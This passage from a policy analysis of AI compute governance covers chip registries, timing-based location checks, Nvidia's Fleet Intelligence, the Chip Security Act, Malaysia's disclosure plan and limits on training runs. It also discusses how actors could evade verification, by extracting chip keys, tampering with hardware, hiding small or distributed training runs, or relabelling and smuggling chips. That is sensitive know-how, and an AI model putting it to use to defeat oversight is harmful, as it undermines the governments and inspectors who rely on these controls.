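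The steps in this table combine proposals from Scher and Thiergart with those surveyed in *How to Catch a GPU* (Ansari, Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

| Step | Who would do it | What exists in late 2026 | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register each chip | Packagers and designers, with inspectors checking | Companies' own records | A registry that outsiders can check |
| Follow each transfer | Sellers and customs officials | Export licences, some reports to BIS, analysis of trade data | A duty to report every resale |
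| Confirm location | Designers or operators, with government audits | Nvidia's software on some chips, site visits | A legal duty for exported chips |
| Declare large sites | Data-centre owners | Permits and voluntary announcements | Malaysia's disclosure law, declarations under a treaty |
| Inspect them | National or international inspectors | Audits by BIS, visits by Nvidia | A right of entry for international inspectors |
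| Check the work | Cloud companies and inspectors | Billing records, software that recognises training | Re-running declared work, meters on chips |

Some of the technology needed to register chips already exists. Nvidia fuses cryptographic keys into each H100 during manufacture, and the chip can use them to prove its identity. Ansari thinks a registry needs engineering work but no new research. The factory's own records also need checking. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes neutral verifiers because no single technique protects well enough against tampering during production.

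### Why inspectors should count packages

Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of the material that enters and leaves a plant. The equivalent account for chips would be

unaccounted for = opening stock + production − shipments − scrap − closing stock.

The result depends on how well the inspectors know production. Suppose a foundry processes 10,000 wafers, each with 60 dies, of which 80 per cent are usable:

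10,000 × 60 × 0.80 = 480,000 dies, or 240,000 two-die accelerators before packaging losses.

Inspectors can count the wafers themselves, but they depend on the foundry for the yield. If the foundry reports 80 per cent and the true figure is 81, the account misses

10,000 × 60 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 3,000 accelerators.

If these were B300s, they would equal about 7,500 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic and have 13 times the computing power at which BIS requires a data-centre licence for Chinese customers. An inspector who knew the yield only to within 5 percentage points could miss 15,000.

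Counting finished packages removes this uncertainty. Each package has its own number, so a missing accelerator leaves a gap in the list, whatever the yield was. A dishonest packager could leave some packages unnumbered, but 3,000 extra B300s would need 24,000 stacks of HBM, which inspectors could look for in the memory makers' delivery records. Inspectors would also have to see failed packages destroyed, because the packager could otherwise report good ones as scrap.

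### Confirming where a chip is

A registry shows where a chip should be. To check remotely, a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge that only its secret key can answer, and times the reply. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls such machines "landmark servers". Because no signal travels faster than light,

distance ≤ 300,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2.

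A reply within 2 milliseconds therefore proves that the key is within 300 km of the server. A chip in Johor could answer a server in Singapore that quickly. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because congestion can also delay a reply from a nearby chip.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software system of this kind would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. According to Scher and Thiergart, the main security problem is that someone could extract the key. They could then use it to answer location checks from a computer in Malaysia while the chip operated in China.

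The method also reveals little about chips still in crates. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smugglers usually import GPUs legally into a third country, then relabel and re-export them. A chip that never goes into service there won't respond to a challenge, and officials need a registry to notice that it hasn't. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests starting with timing checks and, if something looks wrong, sending inspectors or asking for a video tour, which is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake.

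### Nvidia's software and the bill in Congress

Nvidia offers a version of this through Fleet Intelligence, generally available since May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that operators install on their servers, which collects data from the chips and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. It works on the H100's generation and later ones, but can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity and configuration only on Blackwell and Rubin. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia designed it to estimate location from signal delays.

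On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, to use the software so that BIS could audit their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 2 per cent of the 5.9 million accelerators Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone. Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no penalties for refusing.

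Nvidia has a commercial interest in the result of its own checks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* quotes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying it had "counted every one" of its GPUs at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. American and Singaporean authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. On 24 November the US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Huang may be right about the count, but an official would need the serial numbers and access to the sites to confirm it.

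The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill, but the Act was not yet law.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) might let companies comply without tracking software. It lists periodic site audits and, for chips that American-headquartered companies securely control, certificates from those companies. Audits matter for data centres that are deliberately kept offline, but certificates would give officials little new information unless someone checked them.

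In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) adds that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia later decided to require its own software, which weakens the industry's claim but doesn't prove that the software can withstand deliberate deception.

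The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that attackers could exploit the new features and that some location methods are easy to fool. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill rules out requiring kill switches or features that disable a chip outside a permitted area. Officials would learn that a chip had moved but could not switch it off. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting.

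### Malaysia's disclosure plan

On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that a new law would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that the government also wants to know each site's location, operator and large cloud customers. Of 117 approved data centre projects, 55 had started operating.

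The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that Malaysian ministers expect to put a bill before parliament in 2027, and that it will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls. Data centres would not have to declare other accelerators, so the law would be more useful for enforcing American rules than for measuring Malaysia's total computing power.

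The ministry does not yet know which operators have customers in China. Many operators have promised their clients confidentiality, and those that only rent out space and power may not know who uses the chips. Johari's statements show how little information the government has. On 12 November he said that some tenants had imported GPUs and later re-exported them. Six days later he said Malaysia had received no evidence of re-exports that broke US rules and would need shipping manifests before it could act, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

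Electricity records can help, but they can't replace a count. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* calls it virtually impossible to work out the number of accelerators from power use alone. Suppose an operator declares 5,000 Blackwell GPUs and secretly exports 1,000. At 2.15 kilowatts per GPU, including other computing equipment, and with cooling and losses multiplying the total by 1.1 to 1.7, the possible readings at full load are:

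| GPUs on site | Computing equipment | Whole building |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10.8 MW | 11.8 to 18.3 MW |
| 4,000 | 8.6 MW | 9.5 to 14.6 MW |

A reading of 13 MW fits both. Knowing how efficient the building is would narrow the ranges, but some uncertainty would remain because the chips may be partly idle. Power records would still expose a cruder fraud, such as an operator importing 5,000 GPUs for a building that draws 1 MW. To find the missing 1,000 chips, someone would have to check serial numbers in the racks. Johari has not said whether operators must disclose those numbers or whether officials will inspect the sites.

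### Finding sites that nobody declares

Declarations are useful only if an authority has some chance of finding undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centres above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if their owners do not hide them. Sites that large usually have cooling towers or big water-cooled plants that look out of place on a small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and at 100, the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre container.

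This estimate rests largely on one study, in which software identified every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Chips are also becoming more efficient, so 10 MW supports more computing than it used to. At the ratio Epoch AI gives for Colossus 2, it already supports nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents.

Whether such a site is dangerous depends on what the rule forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would limit the computing power used in a training run. The table shows how many H100s it would take to reach each limit, again assuming 90 days of training at 40 per cent utilisation.

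| Limit on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 | No |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | Probably not |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 325,000 | Yes |

Two of the four proposals use the highest limit, which satellites could help enforce. For the lower limits, an authority would have to rely on chip records, informants and inspections. Concealment makes every limit harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though even the largest of these would need almost ten months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

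Inspecting the large declared sites would take a modest staff. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 MW. About 110 full-time inspectors could cover 1,325 sites if teams of four spent a week at each site every year. The same source estimates that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, which would take up to 2,500 inspectors.

### Checking what the chips do

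Inspectors who have counted the chips still need to know whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run. They could check cloud companies' billing records and use software that Ansari describes. The software recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work.

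Scher and Thiergart suggest that the operator declare what each chip did and that inspectors verify enough of those declarations to leave too few chip-hours for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million, so inspectors would have to verify at least 68 per cent. For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to verify 97 per cent. They would also have to add up the unverified hours across sites, since an operator could split one run between several.

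To verify a declared training run, inspectors can repeat parts of it. The developer saves copies of the weights during training, and the inspectors take one copy, train it on the declared data and check whether the result matches the next copy. They need a computer that both sides trust not to leak the model, and none exists for this purpose. Ansari points out that current versions of the method are also not provably secure.

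Limiting the links between chips could reduce the need for such checks. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry a chatbot's answers but not the data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Ansari is more doubtful, because start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, so a limit might still work for the largest runs, at least for now.

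Governments currently rely on developers to report how much compute they use for training. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check the reported figures.

### What the papers consider ready

The papers' conclusions differ partly because they start from different assumptions.

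| Paper | Main assumption | Ready to use | Not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Governments strongly want an agreement, and states may cheat | Physical inspections with cameras | Most technical tools |
| Ansari | Chip production stays concentrated while the tools mature | Inspections, cloud records, power monitoring, trade-data analysis | Registries and software location checks soon; on-chip meters and proof of training after more research |
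| Koopmanschap and Barten | Only technical limits matter | Chip tracking and monitored sites, which they judge sufficient in combination | Detection of hidden sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents |

All three treat inspection as practical today, but they disagree more about new hardware. Scher and Thiergart believe engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring processor in under two years and attach it to existing chips. Ansari expects on-chip meters to take up to eight years, and attaching processors to existing chips would avoid part of that wait. However, nobody has yet built such a processor and tested it against physical attack.

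In these papers, "ready" means only that the technology works, not that an inspector has the right to enter the building. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and commercial barriers out of their analysis, so their claim that a full tracking system would suffice is weaker than it appears.

### Secrecy, old chips, tampering and authority

Companies object that inspectors would learn their secrets. A count of serial numbers reveals how much computing power a company has, which competitors would like to know, but nothing about a model's weights. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in The Straits Times, recommends a confidential reporting channel for Malaysia. Timing checks can be limited to showing a chip's general region. Secrecy is a stronger objection to re-running training, which requires access to code, data and weights.

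Another difficulty is that many chips were sold before any registry existed. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (evidently H100-equivalents, since the total matches Epoch AI's sales estimate) to a known owner. They think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. If the world's stock kept tripling every year, the chips sold by the end of 2025 would be a ninth of the total two years later. But a million H100-equivalents would be enough for a very large training run if one owner could gather them, so an agreement would need declarations of old chips as well as a registry of new ones.

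A government might tamper with its own chips. Ansari accepts that a state laboratory can open a chip and alter its circuits, but doubts that it could do this to thousands, and proposes that inspectors aim to detect tampering instead of trying to make it impossible. If a state had altered 1 per cent of 100,000 chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

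Destroying 300 chips in testing would cost about $12 million at $40,000 each. The inspectors would also have to recognise the alteration, and sampling would not help if someone had put the same back door into every chip at the factory. Scher and Thiergart propose giving inspectors more physical access where they can't trust the hardware.

No international body has the authority to count AI chips or inspect data centres. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with the consent of the states concerned, and Ansari expects an AI equivalent to need the same consent. He also describes a looser model, the Financial Action Task Force, whose member countries adopt common rules against money laundering and review each other's compliance. National regulators could begin this way without a treaty. But money-laundering checks rely on banks, and a developer that owns its data centre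 has no outside company to make equivalent checks.

Consent may be hardest to get for methods that depend on Nvidia. TRT World reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States a way into Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies. Inspectors approved by both governments could count chips without those features, but they would need access to data centres that neither government has yet offered to open.

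## How long the leverage lasts and who can use it

A control point lasts until the excluded buyer can get a usable substitute in volume. To estimate how long that will be, an analyst identifies the input that will take the buyer longest to replace and works out how long the buyer's existing stock will last. The analyst then subtracts the time the government needs to put its measure into effect.

The best published estimate of how long the leverage will last is for lithography. In *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 ChinaTalk interview, Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new American think tank, argues that China will master etching and deposition machines before scanners. He doesn't expect China to make enough immersion scanners for a large expansion of AI chipmaking until sometime in the 2030s. China already has a large stock of them, having imported about 90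 a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's immersion scanner exports.

Brown calculates that even if China used all its current scanners to make AI chips, its output would stay at around a tenth of America's through 2035. (American output presumably includes chips that TSMC makes for American companies.) If China keeps importing scanners at the recent rate, he thinks near parity is possible within ten years. ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* cites the same research and says that if scanner exports to China stopped now, China could be making about a hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. Both figures come from a group that wants the exports stopped. They are compatible if the tenth is a physical ceiling and the hundredth allows for China's other uses for its scanners.

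How long this leverage remains useful depends on the policy it supports. The MATCH Act's deadlines for allies add up to 240 days, so a ban on scanner sales could begin while the leverage still had several years left. The on-chip meters that Ansari describes would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. If work began now, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2034, and by then China may be making its own scanners.

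### New fabs and Chinese substitutes

TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Japan add sites to inspect, but they don't help buyers TSMC has to refuse, because the same company runs them under American or Japanese law. A new fab makes it harder to deny chips to an excluded buyer only if the fab's owner will serve that buyer, so China's own fabs matter most.

Huawei's output of computing power is under 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026, and Epoch AI expects its chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic to make up for SMIC's lower transistor density, but the first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first such chip. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much foreign HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will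 hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that CXMT's yields are low even for HBM3, which South Korean companies began shipping in 2022.

Huawei's small share of world output is still a lot of computing power. Its output for 2026 comes to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, excluding chips with slow memory, which are poorly suited to training. At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips could perform 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, three times the estimated training compute for Grok 4. Huawei's software would probably lower that figure, and its customers need many of the chips for inference. But the export controls evidently limit how many large models China can train and serve more than they limit its ability to train one.

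### Training across distant sites

Newer methods such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo let chips at different sites train a model without exchanging results after every step. Each site trains its own copy for many steps and then shares only the accumulated changes. For a model with 72 billion parameters, a full set of changes at 16 bits each is 144 gigabytes, which would take 19 minutes to send over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. That is far too slow to do after every step, since a step normally takes seconds, but it is tolerable every few hours, and compression can greatly shorten the transfer.

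The largest published run over ordinary internet connections appears to be Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues described in 2026. It had 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, its compute was

6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, and a fifth of what 750 H100s supply in 90 days. A company with its own fibre network can use far more compute in a multi-site run. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across multiple sites, using around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by outside estimates, although it didn't say how far apart the sites were.

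Someone trying to hide a training run the size of Grok 4's from inspectors would need about 217 clusters of 750 H100s for 90 days. Satellites would miss clusters that small, but obtaining more than 160,000 chips without leaving a gap in anyone's records would be harder. Distributed training therefore makes a chip registry more important and searches for large buildings less useful. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and having internet providers look for the data transfers such a run would need. He accepts that a competent adversary might disguise those transfers.

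### Cheaper training for the same capability

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly reduction ranging from threefold to sixtyfold.

The effect on a fixed limit is easy to calculate. Grok 4's run of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was roughly 217 times what 750 H100s, about the number at which BIS requires a data-centre licence for Chinese customers, can supply in 90 days. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the same capability fits under the limit after

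years = ln(217) ÷ ln(g).

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 750 H100s can do it in 90 days | Years until they can do it in 360 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| 6-fold | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 60-fold | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the middle column gives mid-2030 in the first row, mid-2028 in the second and late 2026 in the last. So if the highest estimate is right, the limit is already too loose for a model at Grok 4's level. The calculation assumes that improvements developers find on large runs work just as well on small ones, which may overstate what a small developer can do. It also leaves out the experiments that come before the final run.

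These dates apply to a fixed capability, but the frontier keeps moving because the largest developers use the same improvements and keep adding chips. If their training runs grow as fast as the largest data centre, by 3.3-fold a year, they will use 36 times as much compute after three years. Even if a developer with 750 H100s had just matched Grok 4's capability by then, frontier runs would use about 7,800 times (217 × 36) as much compute as its own.

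Whether the limit has failed therefore depends on its purpose. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead can be satisfied with a gap of 7,800. One that fears a particular ability, such as helping someone design a biological weapon, has limited time to prepare, and more chips for American companies won't extend it. That government can lower the limit as efficiency improves, but each time it does, it has to check smaller data centres too.

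### *The Closing Window*

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In an August 2026 paper, he examines whether governments could still stop frontier development if they decided they had to. He assumes an international agreement that bans training above a compute limit, moves all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and tracks new production. The agreement would also restrict research that makes the limit less effective, such as work on distributed training.

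The paper lists 15 ways in which this could become infeasible and rates how reversible each is. States could reverse four fairly easily, including a refusal to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to unknown owners and of chipmaking to more places. The other five, including better algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model, are almost impossible to reverse. In the case of a dangerous model, this is because nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a file is gone.

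Barnett therefore concludes that the concentrated supply chain is a "governance asset" to preserve. He wants export controls on chipmaking machines, which at a minimum should go only to countries likely to cooperate with future inspections. He also suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who could instead rent chips from large cloud companies.

The argument for keeping production concentrated is convincing if its premises are accepted, but it doesn't establish how long the opportunity will last. Barnett says nobody knows how much proliferation would be too much, and takes that as a reason to act early. Readers who think governments will probably never want a halt will see less value in keeping that option open, though the same records of chips and sites would also support weaker regulation.

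### The case for fabs outside Taiwan

The concentration that helps inspectors also means one war or blockade could stop most of the world's advanced chip production. Reducing dependence on Taiwan was the central motive for the law that subsidises American fabs, according to Factory Settings' *What Is Economic Resilience?*, by former leaders of the US CHIPS programme.

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 per cent of world output, as reported in Insurance Journal (2026). That figure covers the whole conflict, not only the lost chips. Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026), relaying The New York Times, describes a confidential 2022 industry study which projected that a cut-off of Taiwan's chips would reduce American output by 11 per cent and Chinese output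 by 16 per cent. An older policy exercise in RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* found that Washington would generally have no good responses unless someone had already built other fabs.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. Daniel Carey traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and modelled both a shock to Taiwan and a decoupling of the two economies. The tables matter because many industries buy most of their chips inside other products. For example, a carmaker that spends $20 per car on chips and $100 on electronic units containing $30 worth of chips would use $50 worth of chips per car. Repeating this calculation through every industry shows how much of an economy's output would suffer if chip supplies stopped.

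The 2022 study also found China worse off than the United States, by a smaller ratio of about 1.5, though lost output and exposure are different measures. China's large electronics industry, which puts imported chips into goods for the rest of the world, probably explains much of the difference.

For frontier AI alone, the comparison probably reverses, because the big American designers depend on Taiwan much more than Huawei now does. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that a conflict there would threaten the American AI industry. The 2.7 figure is therefore less reassuring for Washington than it first appears, since Beijing could suffer the larger economic loss and still gain ground in AI.

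*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that dependence on chips makes war less likely because conquest can secure oil or farmland but not a chip industry, since no one country contains the whole production chain. TSMC's fabs would be of little use to an invader without ASML's machines. On this view, building some fabs in Arizona needn't weaken deterrence much, provided China still depends on suppliers it can't capture. But this deterrence only works on a government that gives enough weight to the economic cost, and Russia went to war in 2022 despite its trade with Europe.

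Barnett's advice and the case for spreading fabs both allow for more fabs in the United States and Japan, where an inspection agreement could plausibly cover them. They conflict mainly over sending chipmaking machines to China or to countries that might refuse inspection. Even Arizona's fabs offer limited insurance until companies can also package advanced chips there.

### What China can withhold

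China supplies just over 5 per cent by value of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy, but about 90 per cent of the rare earths they need, according to Ruberry (2026) in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*. The rare earth share matters more, because a missing material can stop a production line however little it costs.

China announced sweeping controls on rare earths in October 2025 and suspended them after a truce with Washington. *Ever heard of Fluorspar?*, by the commentator Powell, reports that the commerce ministry extended the suspension on 9 November 2026, but only to 10 January 2027. That is five weeks before data centres with existing Chinese tenants must have American licences or stop serving them. *AI bust hurts Chinese stocks far more than GDP* (2026) reports that the wider trade truce runs to the same date. Beijing can therefore still threaten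 to reimpose the controls while Washington decides how strictly to enforce its new licensing rule.

Trivium China's *The China Chokepoints Nobody's Watching* describes rare earths as the lever Beijing can use with the least to lose, while controls on batteries would put much more at stake. It adds that China's licensing system also serves as surveillance, because foreign buyers reveal their supply chains when they apply. This gives China the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman described. Beijing has also shelved a rule that could restrict foreign products with Chinese content anywhere in the world, much as the American foreign direct product rule reaches chips made in Taiwan.

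Powell thinks specialised gases deserve more attention. Fabs use nitrogen trifluoride to clean their machines and tungsten hexafluoride to deposit metal, and China produces much of the supply. China's own growing fabs need more of both, so exports could shrink without a formal ban. Powell, a critic of the American AI industry, explains how this could happen but doesn't predict that it will.

The United States can reduce this exposure only slowly. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) calls full self-sufficiency unrealistic and recommends mineral reserves and second suppliers that chipmakers have tested in advance. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), from a commission that advises Congress, warns that such vulnerabilities can take years to undo. It also warns that another is growing, because China is building so much capacity for older types of chip that it could drive other producers out of business.

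### What allies and hosts can refuse

The United States needs other governments' cooperation for nearly every control in the chain. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan each license their own exports, and the Dutch are already resisting the MATCH Act. South Korea's two HBM makers run big memory factories in China that need American licences for their tools, so Seoul has reason to fear pressure from either the United States or China.

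Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can cut off supply for a while even if an ally is reluctant, because the ally's companies fear losing American technology. But the rule doesn't give American officials the right to enter a Dutch warehouse or a Taiwanese packaging plant, so counting and inspection need the ally's active help.

Host countries have the most direct power over chips already in their territory. Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates can cut off a data centre's electricity, stop its racks leaving the country, or admit inspectors, none of which the US government can do itself.

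Brown distinguishes between the chips China rents, imports and makes. A government can cut off access to rented chips at any time if it has power over the operator. Once it has allowed chips to be exported, it can only block future exports. It has very little leverage over chips that China makes with its own supply chain.

### The dispute over selling

Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, argued for years that strict bans would speed up China's drive for self-reliance. In this view, every Chinese developer who uses Nvidia's chips writes code for its CUDA platform and leaves Huawei with one less customer to fund better chips and software. Sales to China also fund American chipmakers' research. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimates that full decoupling would cost these companies about $77 billion in first-year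 sales and cut their research spending by 24 per cent. Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution* notes that AMD earned 22 per cent of its 2025 revenue in China.

Those who would withhold chips, including Anthropic, expect AI systems to do more and more of the work of building their successors. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes their argument that the United States has a limited time in which its lead in computing power could be decisive, and that selling chips would waste it. They also argue that American companies can slow down for safety only if China does too. Huang and others who favour sales see automated AI research as a normal next step that won't settle the contest.

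Rhodium Group modelled two policies. In the first, Chinese companies rent American computing power through the large American cloud companies. In the second, Washington stops H200 exports and enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access. The table shows the modelled ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies under each policy.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
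|---|---|---|---|
| Rent to China through American companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Withhold and enforce | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Another estimate supports the large difference in 2027. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by Hindustan Times, says remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. Losing both would leave China with about 56 per cent of its supply and widen the gap 1.8-fold.

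Withholding leaves the larger gap in either column. Nvidia argues that the policy itself determines which column applies, because sales keep Chinese chipmaking slow and bans make it fast. If that were entirely true, selling and withholding would both come out at 5, and the revenue would make selling the better choice. If Beijing would push its chipmakers just as hard under either policy, withholding clearly preserves more of the gap. Renting would let Washington cut off the service in a crisis, an advantage the table leaves out.

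Beijing's behaviour so far supports the second view. It has in effect blocked imports of the H200, according to Hindustan Times, although Washington allows them and Chinese companies are short of chips. Nvidia can't gain the hold it promises over Chinese companies if their government won't let them become dependent. The argument is stronger for rented computing power, which Chinese companies used heavily until the November rule.

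The rule's first effects offer some support for both sides. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow, as supporters of withholding would expect. Alibaba will train more of its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head, as Huang predicted.

Better evidence should come in 2027 and 2028. It would support Nvidia's case most strongly if Chinese companies trained models close to the frontier on Chinese chips soon after losing access to American ones, and if CXMT's HBM capacity grew faster than Epoch AI's forecast of 100,000 wafers a month in 2028. It would support the case for withholding chips if CXMT's capacity stayed at or below that forecast and Chinese models fell much further behind American ones than their recent lag of roughly six months. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have stockpiles of Nvidia chips that could hide the effect of lost access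 for a while. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have fewer chips in reserve, so delays in their releases would be an earlier sign of that effect.
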